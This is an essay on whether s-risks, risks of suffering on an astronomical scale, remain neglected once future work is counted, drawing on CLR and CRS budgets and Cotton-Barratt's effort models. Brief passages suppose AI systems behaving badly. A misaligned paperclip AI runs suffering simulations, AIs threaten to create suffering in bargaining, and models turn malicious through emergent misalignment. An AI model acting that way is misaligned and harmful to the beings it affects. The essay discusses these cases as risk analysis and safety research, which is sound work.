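# How neglected are s-risks once future efforts are counted?

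## What neglectedness and s-risks are

S-risks, or suffering risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Most scenarios involve a civilisation that spreads through space, under human or machine control, and creates vast numbers of beings who suffer. Few people work on preventing such outcomes. In cause prioritisation, the study of where money and working time do the most good, having few people working on a cause usually counts in its favour, since the easiest gains should still be available. But the suffering lies mostly in the far future, and many people could work on the problem before then. This raises the question of whether s-risks are still neglected once that future work is counted.

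What to do now about s-risks depends partly on how much future people will do about them. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose main focus is s-risks, describes two approaches. One is to find factors in the near future that could irreversibly lock in a path to massive suffering. The other is to help future generations make better use of what they will know about the s-risks they face. The first approach makes sense if later people would come too late, and the second only if they will still be able and willing to act.

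### S-risks and existential risks

Most of this debate relies on the definition in David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016, last edited in 2019). They define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. By "significant" they mean significant relative to the expected future suffering that our actions can influence.

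"Expected" suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by how likely that future is. A 1% chance of 10^20 suffering beings contributes 10^18 to the sum. The restriction to suffering we can influence matters because the universe might contain enormous suffering beyond anyone's reach. If that suffering were included, every preventable catastrophe would be negligible by comparison, and nothing would count as an s-risk.

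Because s-risks are defined relative to expected future suffering, there is no fixed number of victims above which an event becomes one. A famine that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but it would still fall far short if the future may hold vastly more minds than have existed so far. Any estimate of expected future suffering also includes a guess about what later people will do. Someone who trusts our descendants to prevent most suffering will expect less of it, so a smaller event will qualify as an s-risk.

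*'S-risks'* (Hilton, 2022), a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, instead uses an absolute threshold of vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The two definitions agree on the largest scenarios, but they can differ on smaller ones if the future will probably contain a great deal of suffering anyway. Suppose we expect a million times as much suffering as Earth has seen. An event with a hundred times Earth's past suffering would plausibly pass Hilton's test, but it would add only a ten-thousandth to the expected total. The relative definition seems more useful for setting priorities because it compares the event with the other suffering that someone could work on.

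S-risks overlap with existential risks, but not every s-risk is an existential risk. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy individuals in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. There would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, so civilisation would keep practically all of its potential, and the event would not be an existential risk (except in the weak sense that things would be better still if the 10^25 were happy too). Yet 10^25 is about a million billion times the number of people alive today, and Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk. Conversely, a quick extinction that left no suffering behind would be an existential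 risk but not an s-risk.

Other writers relate s-risks to existential risks differently. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists its *S-risk* entry under existential risk. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* counts the lock-in of a worse future as existential. That definition includes many s-risks, but hardly the 10^25 case.

How much the distinction matters depends on one's values. Suffering-focused values are moral views that give reducing suffering more weight than creating happiness. Althaus and Gloor express the difference as a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness a person thinks it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If someone has a rate of 100 to 1 and expects the future to contain ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, then making human survival more likely is a loss in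 expectation, while making the future less painful is a gain. Both are gains for someone with the same forecast and a rate of 1 to 1. The forecast matters as much as the values. Some prominent effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expect a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and on that forecast survival would be a gain even at a rate of 100 to 1. Althaus and Gloor think the figure is far too high. They also hold that s-risks deserve attention under many value systems, including ones in which suffering is only one of several strong concerns.

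As part of their case for working on s-risks, they argue that because so few people do this work, we should expect several low-hanging fruits, and research on the subject may have particularly high expected value on the margin. This inference from few workers to high marginal value is based on a general framework.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative version of an approach that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, first created. It breaks the value of working on a problem into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness is how many resources already go to it. Written out as ratios, as in the critical essay *Against neglectedness*,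 the factors multiply like this:

(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar) = good done ÷ extra person or dollar

The "% of the problem solved" and the "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the marginal value of work on the problem, which is the good that one more unit of effort does, given all the other effort.

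An example with invented numbers shows what the third factor does. Say the world spends $10 million on a problem, each 1% of the problem solved is worth 10,000 units of good, and each 1% of extra money solves another 0.1% of the problem. A donor who adds $100,000 raises the budget by 1%, which solves 0.1% of the problem and does 1,000 units of good. If the world already spent $100 million and the other two factors stayed the same, the same $100,000 would raise the budget by only 0.1% and do 100 units of good, a tenth as much.

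The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt put the same idea in terms of derivatives (Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Effective altruism as mining for gold*). With V for value, S for the share of the problem solved and R for the resources at work on it, his factorisation amounts to:

dV/dR = dV/dS × dS/(dR/R) × 1/R

The middle term is an elasticity, which measures how much of the problem a given percentage increase in work solves. The last term is one divided by the total amount of work.

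*Against neglectedness* objects at length that the middle quantities cancel, so any others, even irrelevant ones, could replace them and the equation would still be true. The formula also breaks down if nobody has yet worked on a problem, because any contribution is then an infinite percentage increase. Cotton-Barratt grants that the factorisation is mathematically trivial. He defends it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. That seems right for any large problem, but the factorisation then helps only if we measure the pieces, including R, correctly.

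### Three meanings of "neglected"

In practice few people work through the equation. They look at a cause, judge that it is neglected, and count this in its favour. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld noticed that they can mean quite different things by it (Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*). He separates three meanings:

1. Extra resources for the cause would allow more promising interventions to go ahead.
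2. One cares about the cause much more than the rest of society does.
3. Few people or dollars currently go to the cause.

Only the claim about promising interventions bears directly on expected value. Oesterheld treats the other two as stand-ins for it. If society already invests heavily in a cause, somebody has probably taken up the best interventions, leaving weaker ones for the next donor. Low spending, or low concern in society at large, is therefore evidence that good opportunities remain. Both are also much easier to observe than the opportunities themselves. Anyone can look up a budget or count staff, but judging the next unfunded project takes expertise and often guesswork. Oesterheld therefore expects most people to use the stand-ins. He worries that they then skip the step of working out what the stand-ins imply about promising interventions, which he thinks is difficult.

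*Neglectedness and impact* (80,000 Hours, 2014) argues that a donor who values a cause K times as highly as society does should expect K times the impact from funding it, all else being equal. In a simple model, society divides its money so that the last dollar spent on each cause does equal good by society's values. If a donor values preventing animal suffering ten times as highly as society does, then another dollar spent on it does ten times as much good by the donor's values as a dollar spent on anything else.

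Having suffering-focused values does not quite justify applying this model to s-risks with a very large K. 80,000 Hours limits the result to opportunities that society almost takes up, and notes that there is no such guarantee for ideas that society never seriously considers. K should also be measured against the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause among those who still find it worth investing in. For s-risks, that person quite possibly has suffering-focused values already, so K for the next such person may not be far above 1. K could also change if society came to care more about suffering in the far future, because society would then begin to take up those opportunities itself.

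Cotton-Barratt uses "uncrowdedness" instead of "neglectedness", because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it ought to get more resources. He gives the example of two gold deposits, one small and easy to dig, the other large and harder. The first digger should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so the large deposit is the higher priority for the world as a whole, even though the small one is the higher priority for the first digger. Similarly, someone could hold that humanity should eventually devote a lot of resources to s-risks and still doubt that one more researcher this year would achieve much.

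### Diminishing returns and the present-day snapshot

The inference from a low budget to good remaining opportunities assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt compares this to a search for gold, in which the first people to arrive pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels, and later teams use heavy machinery and work harder for each bit of gold. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives a real example. Expanding childhood vaccination in Sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large organisations have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

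Diminishing returns are a tendency. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that they do not guarantee that additional resources do more good in the less crowded cause. An empty field may have had poor opportunities from the start.

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* compares a charity's first $500,000 with the $500,000 that takes it from $4.5 million to $5 million. To put numbers on the good done, suppose the charity has ten possible projects that cost $500,000 each. The best would prevent 100 units of suffering, the next best 90, and so on down to 10. If the charity funds the best projects first, its first $500,000 prevents 100 units and its last $500,000 prevents 10.

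Suppose the charity has $1 million today. It can pay for the two best projects, so a new donor's $500,000 appears to buy the third, worth 80 units. But suppose also that other donors will give $3.5 million over the coming years, while the projects can still help. They would have paid for the third project anyway, and for every one after it up to the ninth. What the new donor really adds is the tenth, worth 10 units. Today's budget is the same in both calculations, and the answers differ by a factor of eight. (This does depend on the later donors turning up in time and choosing the same projects.)

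The usual way of scoring neglectedness doesn't account for future efforts. 80,000 Hours defines neglectedness by how many people or dollars are "currently" dedicated to a problem, and its scoring table covers direct annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters. Two points on the scale represent a factor of ten. Hilton's profile estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working on s-risks, and a problem with 50 full-time staff would score between 8 and 10 out of 12. It would get the same score whether the field was about to grow to 5,000 people or disappear.

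80,000 Hours acknowledges that some problems may receive much more future effort than others, and that it has no general way to account for this. It advises against extreme scores and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. Donny Feng argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that neglectedness matters because a neglected area is unlikely to attract much attention from others in the future, so present work there is less likely to duplicate theirs. That is a fair guess for a cause that has stayed obscure for generations, but it needs separate evidence for a young field.

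The period over which to count resources depends on the problem. A malaria net lasts about two years, as 80,000 Hours points out, so the value of the next net depends on how many others people hand out in the same two years. A malaria vaccine needs inventing only once, so all research towards it counts, whenever it is done. Preventing an s-risk seems more like inventing the vaccine, because work may help at any time before a deadline, after which further work can no longer prevent the harm. R should therefore measure total effort, which is the sum of present effort (the people and money at work now, plus the work already done) and anticipated effort (the work others can be expected to do before the deadline). A count of today's staff and budgets leaves out anticipated effort.

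## How much work on s-risks is done today

Present effort is the part of R we can look up, but the figure depends on what counts as work on s-risks. Work aimed specifically at s-risks (direct effort) is small, and there are fairly good figures for it. Work with other aims that also lowers s-risks (indirect effort) could be several times larger, but to measure it we have to judge how much alignment research or animal advocacy does to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale.

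### Direct effort

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. Althaus and Gloor, writing in 2016 with edits up to 2019, called CLR the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks. By 2022 there were two, CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Hilton listed as the key organisations alongside the estimate of fewer than 50 people.

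CLR is by far the larger of the two. The *Center on Long-term Risk* entry from the Charity Commission for England and Wales shows that CLR's spending rose from £1.72 million in 2022 to £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024, while its income fell from £3.38 million to £2.31 million. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) gives an average of 17 full-time-equivalent staff in 2024, up from 13 in 2023.

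Research probably grew less than the rise in spending suggests. About £1 million of the 2024 total went on rent, maintenance, depreciation and the cost of leaving an old office. Staff costs fell from £937,000 to £857,000, even though the average number of staff rose.

The later drop in planned spending is misleading in the same way. The median plan in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* (2024) was £2.11 million, and the plan in its *2025 Budget* (2025) was £1.50 million, almost 30% less. Both figures exclude depreciation and the CLR Fund, which pays for research outside the organisation. But CLR budgeted £836,000 for staff in 2025, close to what it spent on staff in 2024. The cheaper office accounts for most of the difference between the two years' real costs.

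The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has plans for 2026, but its transparency page, last updated in October 2026, lists no full budget for the year. *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, which managing director Tristan Cook posted on 4 December 2025, is the newest account of CLR's staffing. The executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left in August. After these and earlier departures, CLR cut back its community building. It asked donors for $400,000, partly to hire three to five people in 2026: one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. The review gives no total headcount, so the figure of 17 is almost two years old.

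CLR doesn't seem to be small for lack of interested people. Its 2025 summer fellowship drew a record number of applications but took four fellows, down from ten the year before. CLR says it deliberately kept the group small to maintain the quality of mentoring and a high hiring bar.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is much smaller. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sought $200,000 (about £150,000) for 2026, which would pay for the equivalent of three full-time people. Half of that would only let it keep its key staff. CRS also works on suffering-focused ethics, so not all of its work is direct effort on s-risks (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). The newest report on its *Transparency* page is for 2024, so its 2025 spending is unclear.

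Funding for s-risk work comes from few sources. The Center for Reducing Suffering depends entirely on individual donors. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) names Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland among its institutional funders, but doesn't say how much each gives. Longterm Wiki's database entry *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant as $200,000.

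CLR's staff in 2024 and the three people that the Center for Reducing Suffering hoped to fund for 2026 add up to about 20 people. The two organisations' budgets come to roughly £1.65 million a year. Independent researchers and people at other organisations would raise the headcount somewhat. For example, the CLR Fund made three grants worth £128,874 in 2024. So Hilton's upper limit of 50 still looks plausible, though nobody seems to have published a newer count of the whole field.

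### Work with other aims

These figures leave out everyone who lowers s-risks for other reasons. In a 2017 talk, *S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks*, Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute (since renamed CLR), called s-risks "clearly not totally neglected" because some technical AI safety and AI policy work also lowers them. He still thought s-risks got less attention than they deserved, and that this was especially true of interventions that would lower s-risks but no other existential risk.

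Work outside AI can also reduce s-risks as a side effect. The *Beginner's guide* gives the example of political polarisation. Many people try to reduce it because they want governments to work better, and they may lower s-risks in the process. If the best ways to reduce s-risks are also good ways to reach popular goals, the problem is less neglected than a count of s-risk researchers suggests.

Which s-risks a field lowers depends on how they would come about. Hilton reports a division from the Center for Reducing Suffering into three kinds:

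- Agential s-risks come from actors who cause harm intentionally, for example out of hatred or to win a conflict.
- Incidental s-risks are side effects of something else, as the suffering on factory farms is a side effect of producing cheap meat.
- Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes, such as that of wild animals, on a far larger scale.

**AI alignment** is research on making AI systems do what people intend, and it is mostly relevant to incidental s-risks. Daniel's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might run simulations that contain conscious beings, or create worker programs that learn through pain, because this helps it make more paperclips. If researchers can align such a system with people who would object to this suffering, they remove this danger.

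However, alignment doesn't help if the people in control don't mind the suffering. It could also make some s-risks more likely. An AI with completely alien goals might have little use for conscious beings, while one that is almost aligned might create huge numbers of them and get something important about their lives wrong. Hilton thinks that only some of the work on AI catastrophes is directly relevant to s-risks. Daniel uses a toy case to show how much preventing extinction can differ from preventing s-risks. If we could make sure a superintelligent AI shut down after 1,000 years, this would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent any s-risk that needed longer than that.

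Some people in the s-risk field think that alignment researchers are nevertheless better placed to do this work than the field's own members. Most of those who took up s-risks early did so because of their values, and they had no special skill in finding solutions. The most promising measures often require an understanding of how advanced AI systems work and how developers train them, which is what alignment researchers study. They would also be the first to notice when a measure became practical. On this view, a few alignment researchers who kept s-risks in mind could add more than the headcount suggests. But they would need to do so deliberately. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still try to make the failure less cruel, and ordinary alignment research isn't directed at that. (CLR has since built an empirical team of its own, which studies language models, so the gap in skills may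 be narrower now.)

**Work on conflict between AI systems** lowers agential s-risks. Suppose two powerful AIs compete for resources, and only one of them cares about suffering. Althaus and Gloor point out that the other could threaten to create suffering to get its way, and might carry out the threat if bargaining breaks down. CLR studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than they would have been without the change. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an additional goal for others to threaten instead of its original ones. Carrying out a threat would then do less harm to what really matters.

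The wider field of cooperative AI covers all the ways AI systems can fail to work together. Many of these failures would waste time or money without making anyone suffer, so an estimate of s-risk work should give most of the weight to research on threats and escalation. Some work could also be counted twice. The Cooperative AI Foundation has helped fund CLR's research on the kinds of training that might make models spiteful, and that money would appear in the totals for both cooperative AI and CLR.

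**Animal advocacy** might lower incidental s-risks by changing how people treat beings who can't speak up for themselves. Factory farming is the obvious precedent for these risks. According to the *Beginner's guide*, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. People who took animals seriously might also hesitate to spread wildlife to other planets and want to relieve suffering in nature where they could.

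A campaign for larger cages can achieve its purpose of helping hens without changing anyone's attitude to simulated minds, and it may have no effect on the far future. Animal advocacy should count as work on s-risks only where it permanently changes values or institutions, and it is uncertain how far concern for animals carries over to less familiar kinds of minds.

**Research on the welfare of AI systems** is closer to s-risk work. Daniel describes a "voiceless" first generation of conscious AIs that can't communicate in written language. There could be very many of them, and we might make them suffer without noticing. Research on which systems can suffer and how to tell would lower this incidental s-risk.

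Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), almost twenty times the Center for Reducing Suffering's target. The money was for work on AI-enabled coups, new areas such as digital rights and space governance, and building up the field. Each of these could matter for s-risks. For example, a successful coup might put a cruel ruler in charge of powerful technology. But not all of the $3.9 million counts as spending on AI welfare or s-risks. Even work on AI welfare may concern only today's systems and have no effect on how later, far more numerous ones are treated.

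### A weighted count

One way to combine these fields is to give each a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its work that we would count as work on s-risks. In the table below, only the figure of 50 people in direct work comes from a source, and it is Hilton's upper limit. The sizes of the other fields and all the weights are invented.

| Kind of work | People | Weight | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
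| Direct work on s-risks | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| AI alignment | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Conflict between AI systems | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Animal advocacy | 5,000 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Total | | | 190 |

The total is almost four times the direct count. If the other factors in the formula for marginal value stay the same, one more person achieves about a quarter of what we would estimate from the direct count. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where a factor of ten is worth two points, the neglectedness score falls by only a little over one point out of 12.

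The weight for alignment matters most, and budgets and staff lists aren't enough to determine it. Someone who thinks alignment work raises s-risks as much as it lowers them would set the weight to 0, and the total would be 140. Someone who thinks half of alignment work counts would get a total of 640, which is nearly thirteen times the direct count and lowers the score by more than two points.

A single total also doesn't show whether indirect work uses up the opportunities that a new s-risk researcher would otherwise take, which determines the marginal value of adding one. Alignment research might halve the risk from indifferent AIs without advancing the study of threats. The overall problem would then be smaller, but a new researcher studying threats would have no fewer opportunities than before. Daniel similarly expected easy opportunities to remain because the people working on existential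 risks hadn't optimised their work for reducing s-risks. So it seems best to use the direct count for measures that only someone worried about s-risks would take, and a wider count for measures that others have their own reasons to take.

### Why so few people work on s-risks directly

Whether direct effort will stay this low depends partly on why it is low. Althaus and Gloor attribute the neglect of s-risks to ignorance and psychological factors. They cite research on optimism bias in general, but they don't measure how much any of these causes contributes.

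Of the causes of neglect, ignorance should be the easiest to correct, because it should fade as more people read about s-risks. Althaus and Gloor observe that people who discuss advanced AI often assume it will lead to either utopia or extinction, and rarely mention that it could create suffering on a vast scale. A related mistake may be harder to correct. An s-risk could come about in many ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If there were ten independent scenarios, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%.

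Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though, because Althaus and Gloor's article had been available to effective altruists for about six years when Hilton made that low estimate.

Another cause is that people avoid the subject because it is distressing. Althaus and Gloor warn that thinking regularly about vast amounts of suffering is often demotivating and may lead to depression. Publicity wouldn't change this, because every new recruit would face the same distress. Aversion also keeps people uninformed, since they don't learn much about what they avoid. It might matter less as the work becomes more specialised. For example, CLR's empirical team studies how language models acquire malicious personas, and researchers can do that work without picturing any victims.

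Optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance of bad ones, is a general feature of human psychology. It would probably persist even if the field became well known, although a visible disaster on a smaller scale might weaken it. But some people have thought about s-risks and still give them a low priority. Hilton guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is part of why 80,000 Hours focuses more on extinction. If Hilton is right, some of the neglect is deliberate and would remain even if people's biases were corrected.

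Self-interest seems the most likely of these reasons for neglect to persist. People who work to prevent extinction are also protecting themselves and their families. S-risks lie further off, and the victims may be small or unusual minds that don't easily arouse empathy. Daniel took some hope from the history of AI safety, which many people had ridiculed ten years before his talk. By 2017 Bill Gates had endorsed a book on superintelligent AI. This shows that a strange-sounding cause can win support if its arguments are good, but AI safety advocates could also appeal to their listeners' wish to stay alive, and that appeal is much weaker for s-risks.

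Some of the work relevant to s-risks is indirect. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on this, and AI companies have commercial reasons to want models that don't turn malicious, whether or not they ever think about s-risks.

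## Counting the effort still to come

The scale of an s-risk covers suffering over perhaps millions of years, but counts of present effort cover only a year or two of staff and budgets. Comparing the two makes almost any long-term problem look badly neglected. Nobody today is paying to maintain the bridges a city will need in 2080, but it would be odd to call those bridges neglected, because the city's residents in 2080 will presumably maintain them. Future people could likewise do some of the work that is now done for the far future.

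Someone can give future and present suffering the same weight and still make this argument, because it concerns who else will work on the problem. Leaving out later work always makes a cause look more neglected, and the distortion tends to be largest for causes with the longest time horizons. Because the error goes in only one direction, "almost nobody works on this" can't be defended as a rough indication that no one mistakes for a calculation.

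80,000 Hours has a general way to account for indirect effort, but not for future effort. It usually scores only direct effort under neglectedness and lowers the solvability score if most of the useful work happens elsewhere. The formula could treat future effort the same way. Suppose people have put 10 units of effort into a problem and will have put in 1,000 by the deadline. Doubling the effort so far would add only 1% to the total, so it would solve much less of the problem than the 10 units alone would suggest. We could record this as lower neglectedness or as lower solvability, but doing both would count it twice. Either way, we need an estimate of total effort and a rule for how the value of one more unit depends on it.

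### Why marginal value falls with total effort

Cotton-Barratt derived such a rule for problems whose difficulty we can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. In his model, a problem has some difficulty D. Work achieves nothing until total effort reaches D, and then the problem is solved. We don't know D, but we think it lies between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, and we treat each factor of ten within that range as equally likely. Cotton-Barratt then gets this chance of success for a total effort of z:

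chance of success = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

Suppose that preventing some s-risk takes between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each of the four factors of ten in that range. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 25 but takes ten times as much work. Returns are therefore logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of total effort within the range adds the same chance of success.

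The marginal chance of success is the slope of this curve, which is 1 ÷ (z × w), where w is the natural logarithm of y ÷ x. In the example, w is about 9.2. After 100 researcher-years of work, one more adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success. After 1,000, one more adds about 0.011. Cotton-Barratt gets much the same result by starting from a Pareto distribution, which suits someone with no idea of the problem's scale. The marginal chance is then a constant divided by z.

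The same model gives a reason not to rely on a single best guess of the difficulty, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* argues. Suppose the rest of the world will do 100 researcher-years of work and we can add 20. If we were sure that the problem takes 110, our contribution would determine whether it is solved. If it could take anything from 1 to 10,000, our contribution adds only about two percentage points to the chance of solving it.

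"Solved" has to mean solved in time, and the deadline makes a large difference to which effort we should count. Cotton-Barratt also worked out what happens without one. An extra dollar then helps by bringing the solution forward. If funding grows at a steady rate, and having the solution a year earlier is always worth the same, then approximately:

value of an extra dollar = p × B ÷ (R × ln(y ÷ z))

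Here B is the annual benefit of having the solution, R is current annual spending, z is the spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. The growth rate cancels out because faster growth makes an extra dollar a smaller part of later budgets but also brings the solution closer. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with nuclear fusion, using guesses of $5 billion in annual spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefits and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. With these guesses, an extra dollar would produce about $22 of benefit.

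So for fusion, current spending is a reasonable measure of neglectedness, even though physicists will go on working on it for decades. A problem with a deadline is different. If researchers would have found a way to prevent an s-risk with ten years to spare, finding it five years sooner gains little. What matters is whether total effort reaches D before the deadline. (An s-risk in which the suffering had already begun, but which people could still stop, would be closer to fusion, because each year gained would spare a year of suffering.)

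### Early and late deadlines

The rule for problems with a deadline is the basis of a report by Cotton-Barratt (2015), *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Its first model gives the value of a unit of work on a risk as:

v = p × n ÷ r

- p is the probability that we will have to face the risk. It includes the chance of surviving that long, so an earlier catastrophe that might wipe us out lowers p for later risks.
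- n is how relevant work done now will be. People close to a danger know more about what would help, so a year of work today may be worth only a fraction of a year of work then. Cotton-Barratt calls this nearsightedness.
- r is the total effort that will go into the risk before we need a solution, weighted by relevance. We have to estimate it for the worlds in which the risk actually arises.

The model treats the two catastrophes it compares as equally bad. To compare s-risks of different sizes, we would also have to multiply by the suffering at stake. A fuller version includes a constant for how uncertain we are about each problem's difficulty. If the difficulty of one problem could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude, and that of another within three, this constant changes the comparison only by a factor of two. The model also assumes that present work doesn't affect how much others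 do later, which the report's second model does not assume.

Cotton-Barratt used the model to compare safety work for two scenarios. In one, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In the other, it arrives 20 to 70 years from the time of writing. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, estimated the ratios:

| Ratio | Estimates in 2015 | Median |
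|---|---|---|
| p, early ÷ late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. The early scenario was less than a quarter as likely as the late one, but a unit of work on it was worth about three times as much, mainly because much less work would go into it in total. With the other medians unchanged, the late scenario would have had to be 15 times as likely as the early one for a unit of work on each to be worth the same.

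These are guesses from 2015, and the 0.22 isn't a current forecast of when such AI will arrive. The researchers also disagreed widely. Using the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12 instead of 3.3, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt notes that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and he claims only weak support for more work on early scenarios.

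The structure of the argument carries over to s-risks. Many people will be in a position to work on a risk with a distant deadline, but only those working now or soon can do anything about an early one. How large the difference is depends on how fast the field grows. Say 50 people work on s-risks, which was Hilton's upper limit, and assume some invented growth rates:

| Growth per year | Researcher-years in 10 years | Researcher-years in 30 years |
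|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 1,500 |
| 10% | about 800 | about 8,200 |
| 20% | about 1,300 | about 59,000 |

If two s-risks differed only in their deadlines, a researcher-year spent on the earlier one would be worth three times as much with no growth, about ten times as much with 10% growth, and about 45 times as much with 20% growth.

There is also a social reason to expect too little work on early deadlines. Cotton-Barratt points out that if AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, then in most of the other 99% of cases the preparations will look foolish afterwards. It is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on something that will very likely seem like a waste of time.

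### How a neglected cause can be the worse choice

Suppose cause A has received 10 units of effort so far and cause B 100. By their deadlines, A will have received 1,000 units in total and B 200. The causes are equally important and equally difficult, and work done now is equally relevant to both.

By the usual measure, A is ten times as neglected as B. But the value of another unit is proportional to 1/1,000 for A and 1/200 for B, so it is worth five times as much in B. People who join A now may find good projects quickly, but others would have done most of them anyway.

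Counting only the effort so far favoured A by a factor of ten, and counting the total favours B by a factor of five. The comparison shifts by a factor of 50 because total effort on A will be 100 times what it has received so far, and total effort on B only twice. If both grew by the same factor, the error would cancel out and today's figures would rank them correctly. A comparison between s-risks and another small field with similar prospects could therefore still be right if it left out future work. Leaving it out is riskier when comparing s-risks with a mature cause, or with one whose benefits depend on work done this year.

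### The chance that nobody comes later

Nobody knows what A's total will be. Suppose there's a 50% chance that nobody else ever works on A and the total stays at 10, and a 50% chance that it reaches 1,990. The mean is still 1,000. If we put that mean into the formula, B again looks like the better choice.

However, the value of a unit depends on 1/r, and the average of 1/r isn't the same as 1 divided by the average of r:

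½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/1,990 ≈ 0.0503

The value at the mean is 1/1,000, or 0.001. Uncertainty makes a unit of work on A about fifty times as valuable, so A is now ten times as good as B. Cotton-Barratt's report makes the same point in passing when it recommends comparing expectations of 1/r.

More than 99% of the expected value comes from the case in which nobody else turns up. In the other case, our unit is one of almost two thousand, and it hardly matters whether there are 1,990 or 3,000. So the quality of our forecast for a flourishing field is much less important than the probability we give to the field's failing to grow at all. That probability needn't be 50% either. If the alternative remains 1,990 units, A compares with B as follows:

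| Chance that nobody else works on A | Value of a unit for A, relative to B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 10 |

A chance of about 5% is enough to make A the better choice. This is probably the best reason to think s-risks could still be neglected even if we expect much more work on them later.

This result calls for caution because it is sensitive to how little later work A receives in the bad case. 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract somebody. If we apply a similar floor to later work on A, so that the total will be either 100 or 1,900, the mean is unchanged, but uncertainty makes a unit of work only about five times as valuable. That brings A roughly level with B.

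The calculation also assumes that the risk is equally likely and serious in both cases. If nobody works on s-risks later because research has shown there was little to worry about, the lack of work isn't a loss. But if nobody does because people have stopped caring about suffering, that case should count for more, since such a society may also be more likely to cause suffering, though it might not use our results.

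*Beware point estimates* gives an example of how averages can mislead when the factors are connected. A box contains one of two puzzles, with equal probability. One is practically impossible and pays $1,000, and the other is trivially easy and pays $1. The expected reward is about a dollar at most, because the large prize only comes with the impossible puzzle. But multiplying the average prize of $500.50 by the average chance of solving the puzzle, about a half, gives around $250. For s-risks, we should therefore work out the suffering at stake, the relevance of present work and the total effort for each possible future, and only then take the average.

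### How much depends on logarithmic returns

The numbers change a lot under other assumptions about diminishing returns. The table below applies four of these assumptions to the same causes. The middle column assumes that both totals are certain, and the last column assumes that A's total is either 10 or 1,990.

| Value of a further unit is proportional to | B relative to A, both totals certain | Increase in A's value from uncertainty |
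|---|---|---|
| a constant (no diminishing returns) | 1 | none |
| 1/√r | 2.2 times | 5.4 times |
| 1/r (logarithmic returns) | 5 times | 50 times |
| 1/r² | 25 times | 5,000 times |

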